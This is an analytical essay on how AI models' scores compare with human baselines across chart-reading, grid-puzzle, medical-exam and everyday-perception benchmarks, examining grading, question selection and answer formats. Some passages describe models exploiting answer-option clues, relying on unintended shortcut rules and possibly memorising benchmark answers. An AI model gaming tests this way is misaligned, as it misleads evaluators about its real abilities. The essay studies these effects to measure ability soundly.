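The human participants had the same questions, instructions and grading as the models. On the reasoning questions, they scored 80.5 percent and GPT-4o, the best model, scored 47.1 percent. On the descriptive questions, GPT-4o trailed people by only 8 percentage points. Its gap on the reasoning questions ranged from 16 points when the answer was a phrase that might not appear on the chart to 49 points when the answer was a number that might not appear there.

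Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model scored 86.1 percent on CharXiv's reasoning questions without tools and 93.2 percent with them. Anthropic used the same 1,000 questions as the human study and averaged five runs. The published human percentages fit 805 right answers out of 1,000, so each question probably had one human answer. With that many answers, chance could move the human score by about 2.5 points in either direction, less than the model's 5.6-point lead without tools.

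Mythos Preview therefore answered more of these questions correctly than this group of people did, but a more careful group might have beaten it. Wang and colleagues thought the human score was low, and suspected faulty grading or mistakes by the participants. The participants' mistakes now look like the main cause. GPT-4o's grades agreed with those of human graders 98.5 percent of the time when the team checked them. Mythos Preview also matched the answer key on 93 percent of the questions, which would be very unlikely if much more than 7 percent of the key were wrong, unless the model had memorised wrong answers. People's scores also vary widely, from 76 to 96 percent among the six who took ChartMuseum.

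Anthropic found most of CharXiv's question-and-answer pairs in its training data, so models may have memorised the answers. To test this, Anthropic altered 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, which suggests that their scores didn't come from memorised answers.

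Several models that scored between 92 and 95 percent on the original CharXiv scored about 83 percent on an extended version from the data company Mercor. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 93.4 to 82.7 percent. Either familiarity with the original helped the models, or Mercor's questions are harder. Testing the same people on both versions would help show which explanation is right.

Readers can also easily compare a model with the wrong human score. Mercor lists a top score of 95.3 percent on the original test. Its leaderboard covers 5,000 questions, which matches four descriptive questions and one reasoning question for each of 1,000 charts. People would score 89.8 percent on that mix, so the best model's lead would be 5.5 points rather than the 15 it appears to be.

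### What tools add

Anthropic's tools let the model write and run Python programs that crop, enlarge and analyse the image. The tools raised the scores of all three Claude models in the comparison.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap without tools | Gap with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 85.1% | −0.07 | +0.05 |
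| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% | +0.06 | +0.13 |

Sonnet 4.6 scored lower than people when it had no tools and higher when it did. Tools added the most points to the weakest model's score, but they removed about half of each model's errors (45, 45 and 51 percent). This suggests that many of the errors came from failing to make out details in the image.

*OpenVisTool Bench*, a set of questions for testing models with image tools, includes a CharXiv question about a plotted error measure. The model must find the points on the time axis between which the measure stays above −18 decibels in its second major peak. Gemini 3 Flash was right 20 percent of the time without tools and 80 percent with them. A person would probably lean closer to the screen or zoom in.

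The scores without tools are more comparable to the 2024 human study, because the people in it had the same instructions as models that worked from the image alone. The scores with tools are more useful to a company deciding whether to automate chart reading, since the company can supply the tools. But showing that models with tools read charts better than people would require letting people use measuring software too.

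A change in grading partly explains Opus 4.6's gaps. Anthropic stopped removing the model's reasoning from the text that another model graded, which noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's CharXiv score but hardly affected other results.

### ChartMuseum and charts that people read by eye

Thirteen computer scientists wrote ChartMuseum's 1,162 questions without help from a language model. They avoided yes-or-no questions and any that needed an estimate of an unlabelled value, so that each answer would be unambiguous. A reviewer then answered every question independently and refined the wording with the writers. This should raise human scores, because it removes questions that two careful people would understand differently.

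The human baseline was also demanding. Six of the question writers answered 100 questions that others on the team had written, with three people answering each question. The 93.0 percent score comes from taking the majority answer to each question. The individual scores average 90.7 percent, which would have made the first gap −0.28 instead of −0.30.

Most of that gap came from visual questions, which are easiest to answer by looking at shapes, sizes or colours. People got 56 of the 57 visual questions in their sample right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, got 53.3 percent of those in the whole test set right, a gap of −0.45. People must have got 37 of their other 43 questions right, or 86 percent, while Gemini averaged 73 percent across the other types, a gap of −0.13.

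One question is which US city has the highest ratio of rent to income. A person can find the answer, New York, by looking for the city whose rent bar covers the largest share of its income bar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead read both figures for each city and divided them, which worked because the chart printed the figures. When a chart doesn't print them, a model that uses this method has to estimate each value, and it can get the answer wrong even when comparing the bars by eye would have been enough.

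Tang and colleagues tested this weakness separately on generated charts with no text to extract. Each image contained three to nine plots, side by side or on top of one another. The questions asked, for example, which histograms had a long tail to the left, which line was the most volatile or which scatter plot had the tightest clusters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 100 examples of each question. Two computer scientists who had not helped make the charts answered 1,560 questions in total.

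Human accuracy generally stayed perfect as the number of plots rose. Claude's accuracy fell steadily on histograms in both layouts, but on some other types of chart it levelled off, in some cases near the human score. So on histograms, the gap between Claude and people depended on how many plots the designers put in the image, even with the same model, people and question.

Guessing may account for part of Claude's decline. A guess is right a third of the time when there are three plots to choose from, but only a ninth of the time when there are nine. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would drop from 67 to 56 percent without getting any worse at reading charts. People who always know the answer don't guess, so their score would stay the same. The experiment also tested only one model, and reasoning models have improved since. According to Surge AI, several models now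 score over 80 percent on ChartMuseum itself.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

Some makers of tests of everyday ability try their questions on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. An invented example shows how much this can enlarge the first gap. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, and people and a model would both score 80 percent on them. The model always answers 600 of them correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 400. On its first attempt it gets 800 right, and the team keeps the 200 it missed.

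The model scores zero on the finished test. If people find those 200 questions no harder than the rest, they still score 80 percent, so the gap goes from zero to −0.80. When the model takes the test again, it gets about half the questions right, because it had an even chance of answering each of them correctly. The gap is now −0.30, although the model hasn't changed. A second model that is equally good overall but has unrelated weaknesses would score 80 percent and show no gap.

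In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a candidate question correctly, then its expected score when it retakes the questions it failed is

sum of p(1 − p) / sum of (1 − p),

where both sums run over all the candidate questions. In the example, this is 100/200, or 0.5.

The first gap is therefore the most exaggerated, and later models will seem to catch up quickly even if they are no better overall. The distortion is usually smaller in practice, because questions that models fail tend to be harder for people too. If people got only 60 percent of the 200 questions right, the gap on the second attempt would be −0.10.

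Choosing types of question that models find hard also widens the gap, although it doesn't produce the same rebound when a model retakes the test. In ChartMuseum's test set, 510 of the 1,000 questions are visual and 123 need only text. With 123 visual questions and 510 text-only ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about 76 percent and people about 87 percent, assuming people do equally well on all the non-visual types. The gap would have been −0.11 instead of −0.30. Tang and colleagues had good reason to include so many visual questions, since ChartQA has too few. But −0.30 is the gap for their mix of questions, and someone whose charts have printed values should expect a smaller one.

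### Chartography has low scores but no gap

Chartography's charts include survival curves for cancer patients, wind maps for structural engineers and price charts for traders. The professionals who wrote the questions set a range of accepted answers for each, depending on how precisely one can read the chart. For a question about the median height of four-year-old girls, the accepted range is 100 to 101 centimetres. ChartQA's 5 percent rule would allow anything from about 95.5 to 105.5, which is wide enough to include readings from the wrong curve.

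The best model scored 45 percent when Surge AI announced the test. Surge AI's *Chartography* leaderboard has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 71 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports 73.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 72.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, both without tools.

Neither company gives a human score. Surge AI contrasted the models' 90 percent on CharXiv with their scores below 50 on Chartography, and described the difference as the boundary between impressive demos and dependable professional systems. This comparison doesn't show how far models trail people, who might also do much worse on Chartography than on CharXiv. Models with such scores may still not be dependable enough for professional work.

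Chart results without a human score may become more common. The multimodal chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, includes Chartography and no longer includes CharXiv. Surge AI could add a human score to Chartography with fairly little extra work, because other experts already review every question and would only have to answer it before seeing the answer key.

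A comparison with people would depend heavily on which people took the test. One question asks for the size of a stone apron below a drainage pipe, at a flow below the range plotted for a pipe of that diameter. Engineers know to use the lowest value plotted on that pipe's curve, but most models extrapolated. Few people outside engineering would know this convention, and an oncologist who reads survival curves every day might do no better on this question than a model. If specialists scored 90 percent on charts from their own field and the general public scored 40 percent, a model that scored 73 percent would trail the specialists by 17 percentage points and lead the public by 33.

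## The same puzzles shown as text and as pictures

The chart tests differ in so many ways that it is hard to separate the effect of format from the effects of the charts and questions. Researchers can isolate the effect of format by using the same problems and changing only how they present them or ask for the answers. On one set of grid puzzles, switching from text to images changed the gap for o3, an OpenAI model, from +0.04 to −0.67.

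Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report this result in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, first posted in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside, above and below, or counting. It is similar to ARC but easier, and AI models had already scored higher than people on ARC, a well-known puzzle test. They wanted to know whether models solved such puzzles with the same ideas as people.

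### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One ConceptARC puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Here is a small version with made-up rows:

| | Row | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 2 5 9 (red, grey, brown) | 5 (grey) |
| Example | 1 4 7 (blue, yellow, orange) | 4 (yellow) |
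| Test | 3 6 8 (green, magenta, cyan) | ? |

The image version shows the puzzle as coloured squares. The text version, which is standard in ARC tests, replaces each colour with a digit from 0 to 9. The digits are arbitrary labels, so it shouldn't matter that brown is 9 and red is 2.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved the text version of the real puzzle with a different rule: return the second smallest of the rarest values. Every value in the made-up rows appears once, so this rule correctly gives 5, 4 and 6. But for the row 8 2 5, it would give 5 instead of the middle value, 2. Someone looking at cyan, red and grey squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, because colours have no obvious numerical order.

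### Accuracy in text and in images

The study compared o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, so its scores don't show how well current models do. Each model had one attempt at each puzzle. It had to state the rule in words and give the answer as a grid of digits, even when the puzzle was an image. In some runs it could write and run Python.

The human data come from the team that created ConceptARC. People recruited through Prolific saw the puzzles as images, drew their answers with an editing tool and described the rules they used. They got 73 percent right on the first attempt. The table shows the models' accuracy at medium reasoning effort, with the gap in brackets.

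| Model | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% (+0.04) | 75.6% (+0.03) | 5.6% (−0.67) | 29.2% (−0.44) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% (−0.07) | 60.4% (−0.13) | 4.2% (−0.69) | 5.8% (−0.67) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% (−0.13) | 55.0% (−0.18) | 5.2% (−0.68) | 6.9% (−0.66) |

More reasoning helped o3 with text but not with images. At low effort and without Python, it scored 68.3 percent on text, behind people, and 6.7 percent on images. Adding Python made no real difference to its text score but raised its image score considerably, because the model could use image-processing software to work out the grid's size and the cells' colours.

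The required answer format also affected scores. Claude often put brackets around its rows or separated them with commas, which the standard ARC scoring counts as wrong. When Beger and colleagues accepted such answers, Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2 to 72.5 percent, and its gap almost disappeared. No other result in the table changed by more than about four points.

Large answer grids may be another disadvantage for models. With text and Python, o3 led people by 0.19 on the counting puzzles, where the answer is often just a single row or column. It trailed by 0.42 on the picture-cleanup puzzles, where the solver has to remove a few stray cells and reproduce everything else. Some people's descriptions mention a "Copy" button in the editing tool. If the button copied the test grid, people only had to change the stray cells, while the models had to write out the whole grid.

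### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues sorted the stated rules into three groups. Correct-intended rules matched the designers' idea, correct-unintended rules fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect rules didn't fit the examples. Claude's rule about the second-smallest value is correct-unintended. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed on the category 85 percent of the time.

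When the puzzles were given as text and Python was allowed, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27 percent of its correct answers. Gemini's figure was about the same, while Claude's was 19 percent and people's was 7 percent. Some of the models' rules depended on the digits, as Claude's did. Others used a feature that happened to go with the right answer. In a puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked for the examples because shapes underneath are partly hidden, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible.

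If only correct answers with an intended rule count, o3's score falls from 75.6 to 55 percent. The human score is less certain because the team couldn't classify 19 percent of the rules people gave with correct answers. The human score is 54 percent if none of those rules were intended and 68 percent if all were. If they were intended as often as the rules the team could classify, the human score is about 67 percent, and o3 trails people by about 12 percentage points instead of leading slightly.

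The rule a model states may not be the one it used to find its answer. But the stated rules matched the answer grids in more than 90 percent of cases, including when the answers were wrong, so they are probably a reasonable guide to the rules it used.

A model that states an unintended rule may still be able to find the intended one. When the team ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, the rule stayed in the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of cases. Across its four text settings, o3 stated an intended rule at least once for 86 percent of the 480 puzzles. The 27 percent therefore shows how often o3 relied on something other than the intended rule when it answered correctly, not how many of the intended rules it was unable to find.

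### Right rules and wrong answers

With images, the models often stated the intended rule but got the answer wrong. The next table counts every intended rule they stated in the runs with Python, whether or not the answer was correct. Its rule figures for the text puzzles combine the study's separate percentages for correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Correct answers, text | Intended rules, text | Correct answers, images | Intended rules, images |
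|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were shown as images instead of text, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but the rate at which it stated the intended rule fell by only 17. The drop in accuracy therefore overstates how much its grasp of the ideas declined. This is less true of Claude, whose accuracy fell by 48 points and whose rate of stating the intended rule fell by 43. With text, Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 did, although its accuracy was 20 points lower.

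Many of the errors with images were visual. The models got the grid size wrong, put objects slightly out of place or matched colours to the wrong digits. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49 percent of o3's answers, 60 percent of Claude's and 77 percent of Gemini's. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also reports that models often confuse a cell with its neighbours in an image of a 20-by-20 ARC grid.

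If poor vision is the cause, helping a model see should raise its score. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this by having a model describe each image in words before trying to solve the puzzle. The model described each image separately, so the descriptions couldn't reveal a rule that can only be found by comparing images. Adding this description step raised GPT-4o's accuracy on small ARC-style puzzles from 8 to 20 percent.

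The effect was much larger when a better model wrote the descriptions. On ACRE, a test in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up, the older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22 percent from the images alone, 34.5 percent with its own descriptions, and 82.5 percent with GPT-4o's. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning in this test once it had accurate descriptions.

### Competence and performance

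Performance is what someone does on a test, and competence is the ability the test is meant to measure. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, and it is now important in cognitive science. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate it with two students. One cheats and does well without knowing the material, while the other knows it but fails because of anxiety.

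Judging competence from scores alone can therefore lead to two opposite mistakes. One is to credit a model with an ability it lacks because it used a shortcut, as when o3 gets a puzzle right by comparing the digits that stand for colours. The other is to overlook an ability because the test's format hides it, as when o3 finds the rule but misjudges the size of the grid. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychologists guard against both mistakes when they test people, while AI researchers who distinguish performance from competence nearly always do so to question good scores rather than bad ones.

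People could also use this distinction to excuse any low score, by claiming that the model has an ability the test didn't reveal. That claim needs separate evidence, such as the model stating the rule correctly or scoring higher on the same problem in a different format.

Researchers can look for shortcuts by changing something that shouldn't matter. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues took puzzles from the original ARC and its harder successor and replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. On the successor, it fell from about 23 percent to between 13 and 17 percent. The team suspects that training on ARC puzzles had tuned the model to the usual digits. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process, so using different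 digits for the same colours would be a useful further test.

### People saw only the images

Beger and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test people on the text version, and that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. When the rules are compared in text, the models saw digits but the people saw colours, so the comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the solver or the format.

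The same problem affects the text gap of +0.04. Wang, Huang and their co-authors argue that a grid written as rows of digits is far harder for people than a picture, though they didn't measure this. If people got only 40 percent right with digits, o3's lead on the text version would be 0.37. The image gap of −0.67 is a fairer comparison because people and models both saw images, although they answered in different ways.

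Beger and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on how people would do with digits. High scores on the text version had led others to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and the models' own rules are evidence about that claim. This is a good answer for the claim about models, but testing people on the text version would still be worthwhile because it would show how much of the shortcut-taking is due to the digits.

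### Exam questions with and without options

Researchers can also keep a question fixed and change how the model has to answer it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with four options each and then with no options. In the second version, the models wrote their own answers, and another model compared these with the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent, and every model's score dropped by at least about 24 points.

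Guessing accounts for about 12 of the 31 points of difference. A model that knew 50.9 percent of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63 percent. The other 19 or so points remain unexplained.

Some of those 19 points probably come from questions that make little sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, and a model could write something true about the tooth that doesn't match the answer key. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) avoided much of this problem in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, a study of 27 models, by removing questions whose wording referred to the options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters still scored 30 to 40 points higher with options, so unanswerable questions can't explain the whole gap.

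Options also help because a model can eliminate some of them. A model that can't name a disease may still be able to rule out two of the four listed diseases because they don't fit the symptoms, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25 to 50 percent. If the models in the medical study still got every question right that they could answer without options, they must have chosen correctly on about 64 percent of the others, more than the 50 percent expected from ruling out two options every time and guessing between the remaining two.

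In calculations, answer options can also help a model recover from a mistake. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 atmospheric science problems. Models that had calculated a wrong value often picked the nearest option, and some stated that their value wasn't on the list. Raman and colleagues found that picking the nearest option explained only about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

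Finally, the options can contain clues. The right answer may be worded differently from the wrong ones, or it may be the odd one out. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question or any picture. It got 39 percent right on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, and 51 percent on MMMU-Pro, which has pictures and ten options per question. When a model does see the question, its score doesn't show whether it used these clues.

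People can also guess, eliminate options and notice clues, so removing the options would probably lower human scores too. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored 94.7 percent with options and human experts scored 87.0 percent, a difference of 7.7 points. There is no human score without options. The models lost so many points without them that they would still lead only if the experts also lost many.

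Answer options can also lower scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that removing them made reasoning models more accurate on HiToM, which tests whether a model can work out what one person thinks another believes. With options, these models often stopped following the story step by step and tried to justify one of the choices instead. But Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode did slightly worse when the options were removed, falling from 55.7 to 51.0 percent.

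## Two 2026 tests of what people find easy

Two tests from autumn 2026 cover things people do with little effort, such as counting mugs or judging whether a car will fit between two others. In October, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reported that people got 93.1 percent of its questions right and the best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 percent. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported that the five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right.

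The gap on Sixth Sense, a test from the companies Scale AI and Elorian, is −0.40. The headline results for Google's First Exam don't include a human score, but nobody can score above 100 percent, so the five best models trail people by at most 0.04 on a single try. The contrast between the two tests therefore holds however well people do on First Exam.

### What the questions look like

Every Sixth Sense question is about a picture or a silent video, and the answer is supposed to be something the scene implies but doesn't show. One is whether the letter T in a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. Another is what would have to happen to a robot before it could move by itself. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, answered that the robot would need power and a program to turn its wheels. The right answer is that someone has to turn the robot over, because it is lying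 upside down.

First Exam has text-only questions and questions with a picture. Each tests one elementary skill, such as simple arithmetic, following a formatting instruction or naming colours. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them (four). Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order.

The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

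| | Sixth Sense | First Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 522 | 544 |
| Material | 288 pictures, 234 videos | Text, some with a picture |
| Answer | Free text that must meet every criterion | Short text with a definite answer |
| Check that people find it easy | Three rounds of review | Question writers' judgement |
| Role of models in choosing questions | None | At least one error on the original question |
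| Human score | 93.1% | None in the headline results |
| Best models, single try | 53.6% | 96–98% |

### How the teams chose their questions

Guo and colleagues' annotators wrote 3,466 tasks. Reviewers cut these to 1,164, then 559 and finally 522 in three rounds. They mostly rejected tasks whose answer was plainly visible or on which people might reasonably disagree. They did not use models to select tasks.

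Kelly and colleagues started from elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if it was simple, it needed no special knowledge and a wrong answer would look absurd. At least one of five models, each given four tries, also had to get it wrong.

First Exam's filter was weak, so its scores need not be lower than the other test's, even though keeping questions that models get wrong usually makes a test harder for them. If all five models had a 95 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Many questions that models nearly always get right could therefore have passed. The panel also included a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and dates from May and June 2026, so the best models in November were newer.

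First Exam may get harder for models if Google adds questions from the public. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that the leading models still fail.

### When every criterion must be met

Each Sixth Sense task has a list of required points, and an answer counts as correct only if it contains all of them. This is stricter than it may look, because a model that includes each point with probability p, independently of the others, passes a task with k points with probability pᵏ.

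This rule widens the gap between a weaker and a stronger test-taker. Suppose people meet each criterion 95 percent of the time and a model does so 70 percent of the time:

| Criteria in the task | People pass | Model passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | −0.25 |
| 2 | 90% | 49% | −0.41 |
| 3 | 86% | 34% | −0.51 |

With credit for each criterion met, the gap would be −0.25 in all three rows.

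The rule can't be the main reason for GPT-6 Astra's low score, because 373 of the 522 tasks (71.5 percent) have only one criterion. GPT-6 Astra got the equivalent of 280 tasks right. Even if all 280 had only one criterion, it would have scored only 75 percent on the single-criterion tasks. People got 486 tasks right. At most 149 of those had several criteria, so people scored at least 90 percent on the single-criterion tasks. The gap on those tasks is therefore at least 15 percentage points, and probably much more, since GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have failed every task with several criteria.

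The choice of grader matters even less. The grader, Claude Opus 5, compared each answer with the criteria and a reference answer written by a person, without seeing the picture or video. When Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google regrade GPT-6 Astra's answers, its score on one attempt per task ranged from 50.8 to 54.2 percent across the three graders. All three used the same reference answers, though, so this check couldn't reveal mistakes in them.

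Some of the reference answers look debatable. One question is what caused a pile of debris. GPT-6 Astra answered that an earthquake had probably toppled the gravestones, but the reference answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. Another question is who in a room is paying the least attention to a meeting. GPT-6 Astra's answer was a man looking at the camera, while the reference answer is a woman looking down.

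People's high score limits how many such cases there can be, unless the people who took the test shared the writers' assumptions. They may have, since Guo and colleagues describe both groups as annotators and warn that the social questions measure agreement with their annotators rather than the truth about the people shown. But GPT-6 Astra's gap was nearly as large on physical and spatial questions (−0.41) as on social ones (−0.43), and whether two books would fit on a shelf is less a matter of opinion.

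Guo and colleagues call social understanding the models' weakest area, with an average score of 24.4 percent against 34.1 percent on the rest of the test. But people also did worse on social questions, scoring 89.1 percent against about 94 percent on the rest. The gap between models and people is therefore only about five points wider on social questions than on the rest of the test.

### Other explanations for the contrast

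Video made Sixth Sense harder for most models, but this explains little of the contrast. On pictures alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.6 percent and people 94.1 percent, so the gap is almost the same as on the whole test.

First Exam's text questions can't account for the high scores either. A model that gets 3 percent of all the questions wrong, with every error on a question with a picture, would reach Sixth Sense's 46 percent error rate on those questions only if they made up less than 7 percent of the test. That is unlikely for a test with separate categories for counting objects and identifying colours.

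The models also differ. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model on First Exam, while Sixth Sense used the earlier GPT-6 Astra. One update can raise a score substantially, as on Sixth Sense, where GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6 percent. But even if GPT-6 Astra improved by as much, it would score only about 69 percent.

Most of the contrast therefore probably comes from the questions themselves. Sixth Sense questions require an inference from what is visible, and First Exam questions mostly don't. Sixth Sense questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as more crowded scenes or smaller important details. The published scores can't separate these explanations because no picture has both kinds of question.

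Giving both tests to the same people and models would show how much the choice of models matters and provide a human score for First Exam. To learn why the questions differ in difficulty, someone would also have to write both kinds of question about the same pictures. A picture of mugs, for example, could have one question about how many are steaming and another about which was poured first, both with one-word answers.

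### Right once or right every time

Kelly and colleagues care more about whether models are right every time than about the 96 to 98 percent. For each family of questions, they compare a lenient score, which gives credit if the model succeeds at least once, with a strict score, which gives credit only if it succeeds consistently across repeated tries and variations. The five best models all had lenient scores of 100 percent, but their strict scores averaged 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the two scores differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

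Even a low error rate lowers a consistency score considerably. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). For 16 in a row, or four tries at each question in a family, the figure is only 61 percent. The actual average of 86 percent is close to the first figure and well above the second. The fall from about 97 to 86 percent therefore needn't mean that the models are more erratic than their error rate suggests.

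The consistency score shows how widely the best models' errors are spread. They fell short on about 14 percent of the families. If they had always failed the same few families and no others, their consistency would also have been about 97 percent. The wider spread makes it harder for a company to avoid the errors by ruling out one or two kinds of task.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. If someone has a 93.1 percent chance of getting any Sixth Sense question right and their errors are independent, they will get four questions in a row right only 75 percent of the time. First Exam's questions are probably easier for people, but tired or hurried people still misread signs and miscount mugs. Comparing the models' 86 percent with an assumed 100 percent for people would exaggerate the gap. For a fair comparison, people would have to answer whole families of questions, ideally more than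 once and without noticing that the questions are related.

The human data in Sixth Sense isn't enough to calculate a consistency score. Twenty people gave 522 confidence ratings in total, which matches the number of tasks, so each task apparently had one human answer. One answer per task is enough to estimate people's average accuracy to within about two percentage points, but not to show whether the same person would answer a question correctly again, or which questions people tend to disagree on. People said they were unsure about 63 of their answers, but 86 percent of those were right.

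### Whether "perception" means the same thing

Both teams conclude that faulty visual perception causes most of the models' failures. Guo and colleagues attribute 53 percent of failures on Sixth Sense to it, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of wrong answers on First Exam to it, though the two percentages measure different things.

The figure for Sixth Sense is the share of failures attributed to each cause. Claude Opus 5 labelled 8,573 failures by 24 models. For each failure, it read the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer, then chose the main cause from a list. The table groups some of the less common causes together.

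| What went wrong | Guo and colleagues' group | All failures | Pictures | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | Perception | 19.9% | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | Perception | 12.2% | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| Misread which way something was facing | Perception | 12.0% | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in space | Perception | 9.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
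| Missed the decisive cue | Latent inference | 21.3% | 15.2% | 28.1% |
| Misread something else that was only implied | Latent inference | 19.7% | 11.0% | 29.3% |
| Drew the wrong conclusion from correct facts | Reasoning | 5.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| Gave no definite answer | None | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The 73 percent figure for First Exam appears to be the share of failures that were on visual perception questions. Kelly and colleagues assigned each question to a single skill so that a failure would indicate which skill was missing, and they contrast visual perception with text and symbolic tasks. If so, a wrong answer to a visual perception question counts towards the 73 percent even if the model saw everything correctly and then miscounted. Counted the same way, all failures on Sixth Sense would be visual, since every question has a picture or a video.

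The share of errors that come from one type of question also depends on how many questions of that type the test contains. If 73 percent of First Exam's questions were about visual perception, 73 percent of the errors would be too, even if models did equally well on every type. Kelly and colleagues say the failures are "heavily concentrated" in visual perception, which implies that visual perception makes up a much smaller share of the questions.

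Perception causes most failures on Sixth Sense, even though its reviewers threw out tasks that tested only eyesight. A model can't infer much from a scene it has misread. In one task, it has to work out what a fish would hit if it kept swimming the same way. GPT-6 Astra answered a coral-covered rock to the lower left, but the fish is facing down, so the reference answer is the sandy bottom. Some tasks that test only eyesight also seem to have slipped through the review. In one, the model has to tell whether the actors in white costumes are touching any of the others, which someone could answer just by looking closely.

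The fish example also shows why the labels are uncertain. GPT-6 Astra may have misread which way the fish was facing, or it may have seen the direction correctly and misjudged where the path would lead. Claude Opus 5 couldn't see the picture and had only a one-sentence answer to go on. The reference answer mentions the fish's direction, so misreading the direction was the obvious label to choose.

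The same problem weakens another of Guo and colleagues' findings. On tasks that at least five models failed, Claude Opus 5 typically assigned the same cause to 80 percent of those models' failures, which the team takes as a sign that the failures are systematic. They may be, but Claude Opus 5 saw the same question and reference answer for every failure on a task, which could have led it to choose the same label even when the models had gone wrong in different ways.

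Perception's share also depends on where the line between perception and inference is drawn. Guo and colleagues count the most common cause, "missed the decisive cue", as a failure of inference, but if a model overlooks a dropped handkerchief, one could just as well call that a failure to see. Moving this cause into the perception group would raise perception's share from 53 to about 75 percent. Comparing pictures alone, which is fairer because First Exam has no video questions, would raise it from 53 to 66 percent. Either change would bring the figure closer to First Exam's 73 percent, but only by coincidence, because First Exam's figure is a share of question types rather than causes.

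### What happened when models could look again

Changing how a model works on a question gives better evidence of why it fails than labels do. Guo and colleagues tested four models on 388 of the tasks, using software that let the models crop, enlarge and resample the pictures and videos. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 54.4 to 59.3 percent. Across all four models, failures fell from 944 to 759.

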